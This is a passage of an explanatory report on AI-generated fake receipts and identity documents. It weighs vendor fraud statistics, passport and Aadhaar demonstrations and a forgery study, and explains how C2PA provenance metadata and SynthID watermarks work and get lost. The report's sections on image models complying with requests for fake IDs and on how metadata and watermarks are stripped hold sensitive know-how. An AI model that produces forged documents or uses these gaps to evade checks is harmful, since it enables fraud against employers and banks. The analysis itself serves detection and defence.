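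Both firms profit from alarm about fake receipts. AppZen claims on its page that "only AppZen is adapting" to these scams, although Expensify, SAP Concur and the travel software firm Navan all announced detection tools in 2025. In the same release as the survey, Emburse's chief revenue officer calls AI-powered prevention and detection "the only effective defense." Their numbers may still be right, but nobody outside the two firms has checked them. The evidence is enough to show that generated receipts reached real claims at many companies and became a common kind of fake there, but an employer can't use it to work out how many of its own receipts are false.

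### Figures from outside the expense software firms

The best-known independent source is the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body that regularly asks its members to submit the largest workplace fraud they investigated in the previous 18 months. In the survey that the New York Times cited in 2025, about 13% of the cases involved inflated or invented expenses, with a median loss of $50,000. An employee would need about 495 generated receipts at $101 each to reach that sum. Because the ACFE collects large frauds, its data leaves out small ones, such as a couple of fake lunch receipts, and can't confirm or refute AppZen's figures.

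*Arméchef förfalskade kvitton för 83 000 kronor*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, cites the ACFE's 2026 study as finding that a typical fraud runs for 12 months before anyone discovers it. A scheme that began with ChatGPT's new image generator in spring 2025 would therefore typically have surfaced only in spring 2026. Mason Wilder, the ACFE's research director, told the New York Times that members blame AI for increasing expense fraud and making it harder to detect. His account is independent of the vendors' data, but it relies on what members report and includes no count of cases.

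Surveys of finance staff mostly record impressions. *AI Tools Fuel Rise in Fake Business Receipts as Companies Lose Millions*, in IBTimes UK, reports that nearly 30% of finance staff surveyed by Medius, a seller of finance software, had seen a rise in falsified receipts. It also reports that the head of Rydoo, an expense software firm, puts the AI-made share at only a small percentage. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, cites a survey in which 74% of UK finance leaders believed that employees could exploit AI to manipulate expenses. The answer reflects what they think is possible, and the demonstrations of March 2025 had already shown that it was. Dagens PS reports that only 7% of the 713 respondents to a study by the ACFE and the software company SAS thought their employer was prepared for AI-driven fraud.

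Some accountants doubt that any of this is new. Ian Pay, head of data analytics and tech at ICAEW, said in November 2025 that he had yet to see a generated receipt that would fool him, and that companies are in real trouble only if they approve claims without checking them. His own experience proves little, because he would not have recognised a receipt that fooled him as fake. His point about checking is stronger, since proper review would also stop many older frauds. *Fake Invoices and Receipts in Accounting*, by Thornton, Aljuaid and colleagues, argues instead that forgers used to be limited by their skill and by the time each fake took, and that AI removes both limits. AppZen's small claims fit this argument. But older methods still work, and the extra speed hardly matters to someone forging a few high-value documents.

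### A fraud with ordinary editing software

Dagens PS reports AppZen's figures alongside a Norwegian case that needed no image generator. A former army manager confessed to gross fraud and document forgery over a trip to Orlando. He had travelled with his family but altered the paperwork to show that he had gone alone on duty. According to the indictment, he used "Adobe Pro", presumably the PDF editor Acrobat Pro, to delete his relatives' names from the flight tickets and accommodation papers. He also changed the number of people staying in the rented apartment and claimed $250 for food and drink that nobody had consumed.

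The army paid him 82,393 Norwegian kroner, or roughly $8,800 at the exchange rate Dagens PS uses. That is about 44 times the average claim per employee in AppZen's data. The documents were genuine apart from the edits, and would not have carried any AI company's metadata or marker. Dagens PS doesn't mention any change to the totals. If he left them as they were, they would have matched his card statement, so checking it would not have exposed the edits. The airline and the landlord knew how many people had travelled, but a reviewer would have had to ask them.

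An employee discovered the fraud after finding the receipts by chance. The armed forces reported the man to the police on 26 January 2026, after he had left his management post, and he retired in March. He faces up to six years in prison, although a confession normally reduces the sentence in Norway. The district court scheduled his case for late September.

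## Generated passports and identity cards

Unlike receipts and travel papers, which come from many businesses, a passport or identity card has one issuer. That issuer keeps a record of the document and designs it to resist copying, so a picture of the document should be less useful to a forger than a picture of a receipt. How much less useful depends on whether anyone checks the record or the security features, and the people who posted generated identity documents in 2025 did not test that.

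### The passport of April 2025

On 1 April 2025, a week after OpenAI released its new image generator, the Polish investor Borys Musielak posted a picture of a passport on X. He wrote that he had made "a replica of my own passport" with GPT-4o in five minutes, and that most automated KYC ("know your customer") systems would probably accept it. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges use KYC checks to verify a customer's identity before opening an account. The Finanser's *I can create a fake Chris in minutes thanks to AI* (2025) reproduces the post.

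The picture showed that ChatGPT could imitate a passport page. The claim about KYC was a prediction, but the press soon reported it as something that had happened. The Times of India wrote that the passport had passed basic checks used by Revolut, a banking app, and Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and The Finanser repeated the claim. Paganini (2025), in *Expert used ChatGPT-4o to create a replica of his passport*, put "bypassing KYC" in the headline, but the article says only that the document was realistic enough to do so.

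Musielak has since denied the story. He told L33tz, in *AI-Passport Scares Are Pushing For Digital IDs*, that the newspaper "made it up", that he had never tried the passport on any KYC system, and that he was sure it would fail a proper one. This is hard to reconcile with his post, unless he thinks most automated systems are not proper ones. He also invests in Authlogic, an electronic identity firm, and his post recommended electronic identity wallets as the only way forward. The denial deserves more trust than the prediction because it makes generated passports look less dangerous, which does not help his investment.

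Biometric Update's *Social buzzes with ChatGPT-generated passports and ID cards* reports that ChatGPT soon began to refuse such requests. Some of the documents it still produced had "sample", "not for official use" or "demo" written over them. These were the only visible markers in the 2025 cases that explicitly labeled a document as not real. The article says OpenAI may have introduced them, but quotes no statement from the company. The model may instead have reproduced them from published specimens, in which case nobody could rely on them continuing to appear.

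### Aadhaar and PAN cards

Users in India tried the same thing with Aadhaar and PAN cards. Aadhaar is the national identity system, which links a person's number to a photo, fingerprints and iris scans. A PAN card shows the Permanent Account Number used for tax. Business Today's *Fake Aadhaar cards spark concern* (2025) describes Aadhaar mock-ups with QR codes and identity numbers, some showing ordinary users and others showing Sam Altman or Elon Musk. In the magazine's test, ChatGPT nearly matched the layout, including the red bar and the government motifs, but the faces did not look real.

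Nearly any clerk would recognize an Aadhaar card for Elon Musk as a joke, but a card with an ordinary face lacks that clue. One user quoted in Outlook Business' *Beware! ChatGPT's Image Generator Can Create 'Fake' Aadhaar, PAN Cards* said ChatGPT had made a PAN card "in seconds". But legal experts cited in Angel One's *ChatGPT Can Generate Fake Aadhaar and PAN Cards* pointed out that a generator cannot create a number linked to the government's database, so the card would fail official verification.

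Fake Indian cards were also already easy to buy. *DIY Fraud* (Rizwan, 2025) described a thriving underground market in fake Aadhaar cards, PAN cards and birth certificates, which the security firm CloudSEK had investigated. The article appeared on 20 March 2025, five days before ChatGPT's new image generator.

In November, Harveen Singh Chadha of the Indian company Sarvam AI repeated the demonstration with Nano Banana Pro, then Google's newest image model. He made a PAN card and an Aadhaar card for an invented "Twitterpreet Singh". KVN's *Bengaluru techie creates fake PAN, Aadhaar proofs using Nano Banana Pro* describes them as looking very genuine apart from a small Gemini logo in the corner. NDTV's *Bengaluru Techie Flags AI Misuse After Creating Fake Aadhaar, PAN Cards* (2025) quotes Chadha as writing that older image verification systems were "doomed to fail", but mentions no attempt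 to test the cards on one. OECD's *Google's AI Tool Sparks Identity Fraud Fears in India* (2025), an entry in an AI incident monitor, describes harm that such cards could cause if used maliciously.

KVN's newspaper later asked Gemini for a PAN card in the name of Bruce Wayne. Gemini refused and explained that it could not create official documents "even for fictional characters". KVN concluded that Google had probably reacted to Chadha's post, but the article contains no statement from Google.

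In replies to Chadha's post, two users named checks that could expose the cards, and Chadha answered that people don't carry them out. One user noted that Google's images contain SynthID, which anyone can check in the Gemini app. Chadha replied that nobody would scan every identity document that way. Another argued that the cards would not match official data and mentioned the QR-like patterns meant for verification. Chadha asked whether hotels and airports really scan an Aadhaar card when someone shows it.

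### What an identity check can use besides the picture

Most passports now contain a chip that stores the holder's details and photo, along with a digital signature from the issuing state. A phone held against the passport can read the chip, and software can then verify the signature. An image generator produces only pixels, so it cannot pass this check however realistic its images become. Biometric Update reports that companies such as Inverid recommend reading the chip when someone sets up one of the EU's digital identity wallets. Not every customer has a document with a chip and a phone that can read it.

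The machine-readable zone is the block of letters, digits and chevrons at the bottom of a passport's photo page. It repeats details printed above it and adds check digits, each calculated from the preceding characters by a published formula. The passport number, date of birth and expiry date each have one. A generator that filled in these three digits at random would get all of them right about once in 1,000 attempts. But correct digits show only that the line is consistent, and a replica of a genuine passport may repeat digits that were already correct, an advantage the edited Hippopotamus receipt also had.

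Checking the document against the issuer's database is a stronger test. An invented number has no record there, and an altered name or date of birth won't match the record for a real number. But a lookup can't show that the person sending the picture is the person named on it, so many remote checks also ask for a selfie or a short video and compare the face with the portrait. Musielak claimed that generators can fake these as well. According to L33tz, researchers from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, got past the live check used by the Video-Ident service in 2022 and reached sensitive health records.

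All of these defences are useless if the check consists of looking at a photo. In 2024, for example, reporters at 404 Media passed verification at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, using an image from a website selling fake identity cards. They noted that many sites asked for an ordinary snapshot of the card. OKX may have tightened its procedure since then.

Outside finance, people often check documents without software. The Atlantic's *Deepfakes Are Coming for Your Bank Account* (2026) suggests that a generated driver's licence might convince a hotel receptionist, or a bouncer from another state who accepts a photo instead of the card. KVN raises the same concern about hotel receptionists, and about staff at airport entrances without India's digital entry system. These guesses are plausible, but neither article tested them.

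### The January 2026 forgery study

*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) examined generated documents much as a forensic specialist would. The models ranged from older open ones, such as Stable Diffusion 2 and Kandinsky 2.1, to Flux 2, Qwen's image editor, Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Vinogradov used them without extra training, as an ordinary person could.

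He first asked the models to generate whole documents from a written description. The results had unreadable text, cartoonish styling, badly drawn hands and surfaces that were too clean. Several models put a bear on a Californian driver's licence, apparently because they associate the state with bears.

In the other experiments, the models started from an existing document or card, which should have been easier. Ten of them had to place a clean template without personal data in an everyday scene, such as on a wooden table, without changing it. But they distorted letters, simplified or removed fine patterns, and made some cards an implausible size. Vinogradov also had models replace a portrait and add a few lines of text in the style of the original. For these tests he used privately owned identity documents, which he could not publish, and his own plastic cards with a generic hologram attached.

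The models' limits were clearest in the portrait test. On some identity cards, a laser engraves the portrait into the plastic, which leaves a texture unlike that of a printed photo. When Vinogradov asked for this effect, the models produced a grey digital photo with artificial grain. They also altered parts of the card he had told them to leave alone, smoothing the security patterns behind the portrait and making the tiny text unreadable.

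He concludes that the models reproduce a document's layout, colours and general design, but not the traces left by materials and manufacturing. People may therefore overestimate the danger of forgeries that would survive a forensic examination. This conclusion is believable, but it depends on one person's judgement of selected examples. He gives no success rates and does not rank the models, so a reader can't tell how far the unreadable text was limited to older models. The loss of fine detail is better supported, since he shows it in Nano Banana and Flux 2 as well.

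The study also only partly answers the question in its title, because Vinogradov did not submit any image to a working identity check. An expert with a magnified picture can reject a card that a bank's software or a receptionist would accept.

### Newer models and shallower checks

OpenAI has released several image models since the study. It claims that ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, renders dense text better, and says that version 2.5, released in September, keeps more details when it edits a picture. If both claims are true, two of the faults that Vinogradov found should now be rarer. Neither claim covers engraved portraits or security patterns. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a version 2.6.

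A reporter for The Atlantic used Images 2.0 to make more than 100 fraudulent images with little effort, including passports, identity cards and prescriptions. ChatGPT made one of them, a Washington, D.C., driver's licence, by editing an official sample. A year earlier, it had refused to make a replica of a New Jersey licence for the Axios reporter. OpenAI answered The Atlantic with the same phrase about creative freedom that it had used for receipts, and again mentioned metadata. Google's tools had also produced fake materials for The Atlantic's reporter, and the company said the tools "continually get better" at enforcing its rules.

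The creative-freedom argument is weaker here than for receipts, because very few people outside film-making need a realistic fake passport. Identity documents should also be easier to refuse, because each type has a fixed official design that a filter can learn to recognise. OpenAI says its safeguards for version 2.5 examine an uploaded picture together with the written request to catch malicious edits. The company doesn't report results for identity documents separately, so how often this works for them is unknown.

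The largest test of refusals comes from AI or Not, a company that sells a detector. *Synthetic Identity Documents at Scale* (2026) reports that 16 commercial models produced an identity document in 69 of 75 attempts (92%), with an average of fewer than five attempts per model. According to Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation*, no model refused every request, but only five produced documents that closely matched real ones. One of the five was Gemini, which had refused to make a PAN card for Bruce Wayne seven months earlier.

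The 92% therefore measures compliance with requests, whatever the quality of the output. The layout, lettering and "apparent" security features of the better documents convinced human reviewers, roughly as Vinogradov would have predicted. AI or Not also says its own detector caught every generated document. Both results benefit a vendor, since one shows that the danger is great and the other that its product removes it. Neither shows whether a bank's check would have caught the documents.

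Vinogradov's main finding doesn't help a check that never examines material features, as he acknowledges. He cites the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, on cases in which deepfake or manipulated documents passed verification, and infers that some systems still judge documents mainly by general appearance. Such systems would look mostly at layout and colour, which the models get right.

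According to Vinogradov, the regulator advises checking more than a single photo. A bank can request a short video of the customer tilting the document, because a real hologram changes with the angle. It can also require a high-resolution image, look for microprinting and compare the details with a trusted database.

### Generated identity documents in real fraud

There is little evidence of fraudsters using passports or government cards made with a chat assistant. Musielak's and Chadha's images were public demonstrations. The Singapore cases involved real attempts to pass verification, but the label "deepfake or manipulated" covers much more than generated documents.

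The best-documented criminal case, OnlyFake, predates the new generators. The site, which was the source of the image that 404 Media used at OKX, sold pictures of passports, driver's licences and Social Security cards. Biometric Update's *Guilty plea in OnlyFake digital ID scheme* says it operated from about 2021 to 2024 and offered discounts on packages of hundreds or thousands. Its Ukrainian operator, Yurii Nazarenko, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he agreed to forfeit $1.2 million and faced up to 15 years in prison. SC Media's *Man pleads guilty to operating AI fake ID website OnlyFake* puts the number of documents at more than 10,000 and reports that, according to prosecutors, customers mainly used them to get past KYC checks at financial institutions and cryptocurrency exchanges.

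Vinogradov doubts that OnlyFake relied mainly on AI, although the site advertised "neural networks" and much of the press calls it an AI service. He thinks it probably filled in ready-made templates with ordinary editing tools and used generative AI, if at all, for portraits, signatures or backgrounds. If he is right, the case shows that there is a market for pictures of identity documents and that some checks accept them, but it provides little evidence about image generators.

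OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, its February 2026 report on abuse of its products, covers a scam the company uncovered that involved an image generator but not a government document. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Criminals* says that accounts posing as law firms asked for a fake New York State Bar Association membership card, and The Atlantic adds that they made a card with an image model older than Images 2.0. Lawyers Weekly's *ChatGPT accounts posing as law firms and attorneys banned by OpenAI* says the scammers pressed victims for upfront payments, including a 15% "service fee". OpenAI warned that much of its evidence came from what the scammers had typed, so the number of people the card deceived is uncertain. A victim who receives only a picture of such a card has no passport chip to read, but could ask the bar association whether the lawyer is a member.

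## Provenance metadata and what happens to it on the way to a reviewer

C2PA adds a cryptographic signature to an image file, usually from a company such as a camera maker or the operator of an image generator. OpenAI relied on this metadata in its 2025 reply about fake receipts. The signature is hard to forge, but a reviewer has little reason to notice when it is missing, because most image files have no C2PA metadata.

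### How C2PA works

When ChatGPT generates a picture of a receipt, OpenAI's software attaches a record called a manifest to the file. The manifest follows a standard published by an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It consists of assertions, which are statements about the image, a claim and a signature (C2PA, 2025). Every manifest must have one assertion that lists actions, such as "created" or "edited", and one that ties the manifest to that particular image. The claim connects the assertions to the signer, and the signature protects the whole record against changes.

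A hash ties the claim to the image. It is a short code that software calculates from the file's data. The same data always produces the same hash, and changing a single digit of a receipt's total changes it. OpenAI's software signs the claim with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which comes in a certificate that identifies OpenAI. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check that they have reached the right website.

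To verify the file, software recalculates the hash, checks the signature, and checks whether the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. If a forger changes $62 to $92 and leaves the manifest in the file, the hash no longer matches the image. He can't fix this by writing the new hash into the manifest, because that would invalidate OpenAI's signature.

If every check succeeds, the verifier knows who signed the record and that the image hasn't changed since. C2PA stresses that this does not make the record true. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), adds that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. It lists several cameras and one phone, the Google Pixel 10, that attach C2PA metadata to photos. An employee could use such a phone to photograph a fake receipt on a screen, and the metadata would correctly record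 that a camera had taken the picture.

The standard can also record what an image was made from. If someone uploads a real receipt and asks for a different total, the manifest can list the upload as a "parent" and the request as an "input". In principle, a verifier could then tell an edited receipt from an invented one. But OpenAI says on a help page that its signals don't include the prompt, and that a signal alone doesn't show how much of the content its tools generated or edited. So a check might produce the same result for the Hippopotamus receipt with its changed price and for an honest receipt that an employee asked ChatGPT to straighten.

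A manifest also becomes invalid when its signing certificate expires, unless it includes a trusted time stamp or someone adds one before then. Most expense checks happen within weeks, but a tax auditor may open the same file years later.

### Three routes to an expense system

Suppose that in September 2026 an employee has ChatGPT generate a receipt for a $62 lunch. The file contains a signed manifest and has a SynthID watermark in its pixels. Her employer uses OpenAI's verification service to check whatever it receives. The service's documentation, *Content provenance*, lists four possible states for a manifest: trusted, valid, invalid and not present. A "valid" manifest is intact, and a "trusted" one also has a signer on the trust list. The results in the table are expectations based on the documentation of the tools involved, not measurements.

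| What reaches the expense system | C2PA manifest | SynthID |
|---|---|---|
| The original file | Trusted, issued by OpenAI | Detected |
| A screenshot | Not present | Probably detected |
| A copy saved from X | Not present | Possibly detected |
| An edited copy with the old manifest still attached | Invalid | Depends on the edit |
| An edited copy from software that ignores C2PA | Usually not present | Depends on the edit |
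| An edited copy from software that supports C2PA | Valid or trusted, perhaps with another issuer | Depends on the edit |

The original file gives the employer the most information. The service can return the issuer, the model and the time of generation. A lunch receipt dated 3 September that OpenAI's model generated on 14 September needs an explanation, even from an employee who says she only improved a bad photo. However, an expense system that compresses or converts uploads might remove the manifest, so it would have to run the check before changing the file.

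A screenshot creates a new image file without the original's manifest. Whether the manifest survives when an image is sent in a message is harder to predict. Adobe's *C2PA metadata* says that an image sent by WhatsApp from the company's marketing software arrives with its metadata intact. This shows that sending an image doesn't always remove the manifest, but not what happens when an employee forwards a picture from her own phone.

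Whether an edited copy keeps its provenance metadata depends on the editing software. Adobe's *C2PA metadata in Marketo Engage* explains that cropping recreates the image's pixels, which would normally erase the metadata. Adobe's software therefore reads the metadata before cropping, then rebuilds it and attaches it to the result. The standard is meant to work this way, but a later check can give a confusing result. OpenAI's service reports a manifest as "detected" only if OpenAI issued it and it records an AI-generation action. If the editing software's maker signs the new manifest, the service may report "not detected" for a file whose history fully records its origin. The result can still name the other issuer, but expense software that reads only the main result would miss it.

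OpenAI tells developers to interpret the metadata and watermark results separately, and the service returns no overall verdict. So someone has to decide in advance how to treat a claim when the receipt has a watermark but no manifest.

### 10,217 pictures on X

The best evidence of what a large platform does to this metadata comes from *GPT-Image-2 in the Wild* (Zewde, Ren and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-Image-2 with ChatGPT Images 2.0 on 21 April 2026. The researchers gathered 27,662 image records from X between 21 and 26 April to give people who build detectors real examples. They started at once because X's search covers only the previous seven days.

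They then had to identify which pictures the model had made. After removing 1,147 records that were not photos or had failed to download, they sorted the rest by the wording of the posts. Phrases such as "made with" or "prompt:" next to the model's name counted as confirmation, as did similar phrases in Japanese and Chinese. They rejected posts comparing several models. About 21,500 records remained uncertain, so they used an automated browser to check the posts for X's "Made with AI" badge, which appeared on 53.7% of those that loaded. The text rules confirmed 5,467 images and the badge another 4,750, for a total of 10,217. Elsewhere the paper gives 4,187 as the number confirmed by text, so the total may not be exact.

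According to Zewde and colleagues, X's servers strip all embedded metadata on upload, including the C2PA metadata that should have made most of this work unnecessary. Every picture they collected was a JPEG with no metadata. About three quarters of the confirmed images also had dimensions the model doesn't produce, which suggests that X had resized them. The researchers don't describe uploading a test picture with a known manifest, which would have been the clearest proof of the stripping. But OpenAI routinely attaches metadata to its images, and it's hard to think of another reason why thousands of them would have none, even if the exact total is wrong.

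The watermark could not have helped the researchers either, because in April only OpenAI had the tools to check it.

Few people file expenses through X, so the study doesn't measure how often receipts lose their metadata on the way to an employer. It does show that metadata can be lost without any intent to deceive. Many of these users had openly credited the model, yet their files had no more metadata than if someone had deliberately removed it.

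### Whether expense software reads C2PA

Some expense software checks metadata. Ramp built its first tool for this in 24 hours after OpenAI's 2025 release. Accounting Today's *Ramp releases tool to detect AI-generated receipts* reports that the tool searched the file's metadata, rather than the picture, for markers left by AI systems. Dave Wieseneck, who runs Ramp's own expense system, was highly confident in a flag when the markers were present, but he described the tool as a first line of defence against casual fraud that wouldn't stop a professional fraudster.

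The article doesn't say which markers Ramp used. For a ChatGPT file, C2PA would be the obvious choice, since it was the only signal in the file that OpenAI had described publicly. Searching the file for OpenAI's name is easier than verifying the C2PA signature, and is enough to catch an employee who uploads ChatGPT's file unchanged. Verifying the signature matters if someone has forged the metadata, for example to make a colleague's genuine receipt look generated.

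Other firms describe similar checks without mentioning C2PA. SAP Concur's *Fake Receipts 2.0* describes combining "metadata forensics" with a model trained on past receipts, and reports that the company's audit tool now finds about 18 times as many fakes as earlier checks, which recognized only known receipt-making websites. It doesn't report how much of the increase comes from metadata. The metadata it names is EXIF, an older format in which cameras store details such as the time of a photo. Unlike a C2PA manifest, EXIF data has no signature, so anyone can edit it unnoticed.

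Veryfi, whose software reads receipts for other companies, also checks EXIF data but relies mainly on analysing pixels. It warns that this analysis is much less accurate on a photo of a screen. Expensify's *The AI-generated fraud threat* lists "metadata consistency" among its checks without further detail. Taggun's *AI-Generated Receipt and Invoice Detection* says the company's methods may change and tells customers not to build on any particular one. Such secrecy makes sense in fraud detection, but it means an employer cannot tell whether the software verifies C2PA signatures, searches for a company name or does neither.

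The clearest mention of C2PA comes from Vaarhaft, which sells document checks and recommends that software treat "stripped C2PA fields" as a warning sign. This could work if the file still contains traces of a removed manifest, but the sign is nearly worthless if "stripped" only means that the file has no manifest.

### Why missing metadata proves little

A calculation with assumed numbers shows why. An employer receives 1,000 receipts, of which 10 are AI-generated. Three of those 10 still have their provenance metadata when they arrive, and none of the 990 genuine receipts has any.

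Before the check, 10 in 1,000 receipts are fake, or 1%. The check finds the three with metadata, and 997 receipts remain. Seven of these are fake:

$$\frac{10-3}{1000-3}=\frac{7}{997}\approx 0.7\%$$

A receipt without AI metadata is therefore only slightly less likely to be fake than an unchecked one, so "no AI metadata found" is weak evidence that a receipt is genuine. Treating missing metadata as suspicious is worse, because an employer who did so would flag 997 receipts, of which 990 would be genuine.

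The result depends mostly on how many fakes keep their metadata. If nine of the 10 kept it, only one fake would remain among 991 receipts, about 0.1%, and a clean result would be some evidence that a receipt is real. If none kept it, the risk would stay at 1%. Nobody outside the expense firms knows the real share. It probably falls as employees learn about the check, and those who know about it are also likely to get the arithmetic and menu items right on their fakes.

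Finding metadata is much stronger evidence than not finding it, but it shows only that an AI tool handled the picture. Suppose five employees with genuine receipts had asked ChatGPT to brighten a dark photo and then uploaded the result directly. The check would now find metadata on eight receipts, only three of them fake. OpenAI used to say on its help page that a signal meant its tools had generated or exported the content. It now says only that an OpenAI tool likely "processed" the content.

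### OpenAI's additions in 2026

For more than a year after the steakhouse receipt, metadata was the only signal OpenAI had announced for ChatGPT's images. OpenAI then announced an imperceptible watermark in the ChatGPT Images 2.0 system card of 21 April 2026, but only "internal tooling" could read it. An accountant with a suspicious receipt still couldn't check it for the watermark unless OpenAI agreed to do it for her.

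On 19 May, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it was adding Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. It also previewed a public web page where anyone can check a picture for both the watermark and provenance metadata. OpenAI conceded that metadata "is not foolproof" and that uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots can destroy it. Critics had made much the same point about receipts in April 2025.

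On 31 July, OpenAI added an API for the check, so expense software could in principle run it on every upload. OpenAI's September system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 lists C2PA and SynthID but adds nothing further.

AppZen's series of generated receipts ends in mid-May 2026, so all of them predate the public check, and nearly all predate the watermark. If they came from ChatGPT, metadata was the only public signal they could have carried. The series therefore can't show whether the new measures work. A drop in ChatGPT receipts after May could be a sign that the measures work, but forgers might also have switched to another generator.

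The measures still have gaps. The help page exempts API use of older models that OpenAI plans to retire soon, including gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5, so an app built on one of them could still produce a receipt with neither signal. PDF files exported from supported OpenAI tools have C2PA metadata but no listed watermark, which is a weakness for invoices because companies often send them as PDFs. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out that none of this affects pictures from other companies' generators.

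### How SynthID marks an image

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's watermark works. After the generator produces a picture, a neural network called the encoder slightly changes pixels across it. A second network, the decoder, later scores how likely a picture is to contain the watermark. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the software reports a detection. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, it can mark the output of any generator, which is why OpenAI could adopt a system built by a competitor.

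The two networks learn together. In simplified form, their training solves this problem:

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

Here *x* is an image, *f* is the encoder, *g* is the decoder, and *τ* is a random everyday change, such as compression or resizing. The decoder should output +1 for a marked image and −1 for an unmarked one, even after that change, and *ℓ* is the penalty for a wrong output. The condition on the right limits how different the marked image may look from the original. A larger *ε* would allow a stronger watermark, but people might notice it.

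The watermark can also contain a short coded message, such as one identifying the generator. A longer message makes it harder to keep the watermark both invisible and durable. Young and colleagues suggest using this message as a reference number. If a screenshot had lost its manifest, software could read the number from the pixels and retrieve a stored copy. For receipts, that could restore the date of generation, one of the most useful facts in the metadata. OpenAI's service also has fields for the model and date in its SynthID results, but they may be empty.

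### How durable the watermark is

Gowal and colleagues at Google report that SynthID-O, the version offered to partners, was harder to see than the other published watermarks they tested, and that its decoder missed the fewest marked images after a wide range of everyday changes. They set each decoder's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked images. At that rate, a decoder would wrongly flag about one of the 990 genuine receipts in the example above, or about 1,000 at a firm that handles a million. The thresholds in Google's and OpenAI's public tools may well be stricter.

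The developer ran this test itself, and the test wasn't about receipts, which may be difficult to watermark. Gowal and colleagues found that black-and-white images, and images with few colours or low contrast, are harder to watermark invisibly, and that their watermarks can be more fragile. Young and colleagues also say that robust methods are lacking for images made only of black and white pixels. Das's steakhouse receipt, wrinkled and lying on a wooden table, has plenty of texture in which the encoder can hide a watermark. A clean scan of thermal paper has much less, and some of the fakes AppZen caught imitated scans.

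There is little independent evidence. Young and colleagues assess invisible watermarks as a class but don't test SynthID on images. They conclude that sophisticated attackers can remove even the most robust ones, and cite research in which removal succeeded almost completely with little damage to the picture. Their report comes from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, so it is independent of Google but not of the provenance industry. They had reason to favor these methods, which makes their unfavorable conclusion more credible. OpenAI likewise says that extensive changes can make the watermark undetectable.

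People who pad lunch claims are rarely sophisticated attackers, so the watermark could help a good deal against them. In the example of 1,000 receipts, if a SynthID check found five of the seven fakes that had lost their metadata, two fakes would remain among 992 receipts, or 0.2%, compared with 0.7% after the metadata check alone. The five is an assumption, like the other numbers, and it requires that nearly all the fakes came from tools made by OpenAI or another company using a SynthID watermark the check can recognize.

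### Who runs the check

Even a perfect watermark is useless unless software checks for it. C2PA is an open standard, so an expense firm can build its own reader and run it on every upload without permission. To check for SynthID, the firm needs access to a decoder, and the companies that control decoders have good reason to restrict them. Young and colleagues warn that a public detector can help attackers who study its results. OpenAI therefore sets strict rate limits on its API to prevent misuse.

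Organizations can apply for higher limits, but OpenAI reserves these for public-interest work such as newsroom verification, research and regulatory oversight. Its help page lists "commercial fraud prevention" among the uses that do not currently qualify. An expense platform that handles millions of receipts a month therefore cannot check them in bulk without a separate arrangement with OpenAI. It can use the free default allowance, which OpenAI considers suitable for smaller evaluations.

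An employer can still check selected receipts, through the API or by hand on the public page. OpenAI says it does not keep the uploaded files unless the law requires it, which should remove one objection to sending it employees' receipts. But an employer is unlikely to upload a $32 lunch receipt that the system has already approved automatically.

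## What people and software notice in a fake document

When a receipt reaches a manager without metadata and nobody checks it for a watermark, only the picture and its contents can show that it is fake. Several experiments from 2026 measured how well people and software detect fakes under these conditions. Most come from Scam AI, a company that sells fraud detectors. It publishes the data behind GPT4o-Receipt and both versions of AIForge-Doc, as well as the 10,217 pictures from X, and its employees wrote a study of loan documents. The company benefits if people are bad at spotting fakes, so independent results from universities in Montréal and Sichuan are a useful check on its work.

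### Receipts generated from scratch

*GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared people with five language models on 1,235 receipt images. OpenAI's models generated 935 of them, and the other 300 were pictures of genuine receipts from public collections. For each fake, GPT-4o wrote the text of the receipt, with instructions to get the item totals, the subtotal and the 8.25% tax right. GPT-Image-1 then rendered the text as a photo of creased paper.

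Thirty people recruited online judged the receipts' typography, layout and any visible faults, and gave each picture a realism score from 1 to 5, typically within 14 seconds. Genuine receipts averaged 4.47 and generated ones 2.60. This gap of 1.87 points was wider than any language model's. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, with a gap of 1.38.

The researchers treated a rater's score of 3 or less as a verdict of "generated" and compared it with the models' explicit verdicts. They did not ask the raters which receipts were fake.

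| Evaluator | Accuracy | F1 | Generated receipts caught | Genuine receipts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.2% | 0.975 | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.8% | 0.890 | 80.7% | 2.3% |
| People | 79.7% | 0.852 | 77.0% | 12.0% |
| Grok 4 | 78.0% | 0.873 | 99.9% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 63.1% | 0.685 | 53.0% | 5.7% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 32.6% | 0.204 | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Calling every receipt generated | 75.7% | 0.862 | 100% | 100% |

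F1 combines the share of fakes an evaluator catches with the share of its flags that are correct. It is a poor measure here because three quarters of the receipts were fake, so someone who called every receipt fake would score 0.862. That is slightly higher than the people scored, although they could clearly tell many of the fake receipts from the genuine ones. Grok 4 also had a higher F1 than the people, even though it flagged nine out of ten genuine receipts as fake.

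The ranking also depends on the cut-off. If a score of 4 had also counted as "generated", the people's F1 would have risen to 0.917, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they would have flagged 31% of the genuine receipts. Only Claude beats the people at every cut-off. According to the paper, each person rated about 100 pictures, but its counts of single and repeated ratings add up to 1,377, or about 46 per person.

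### A receipt whose sum fails

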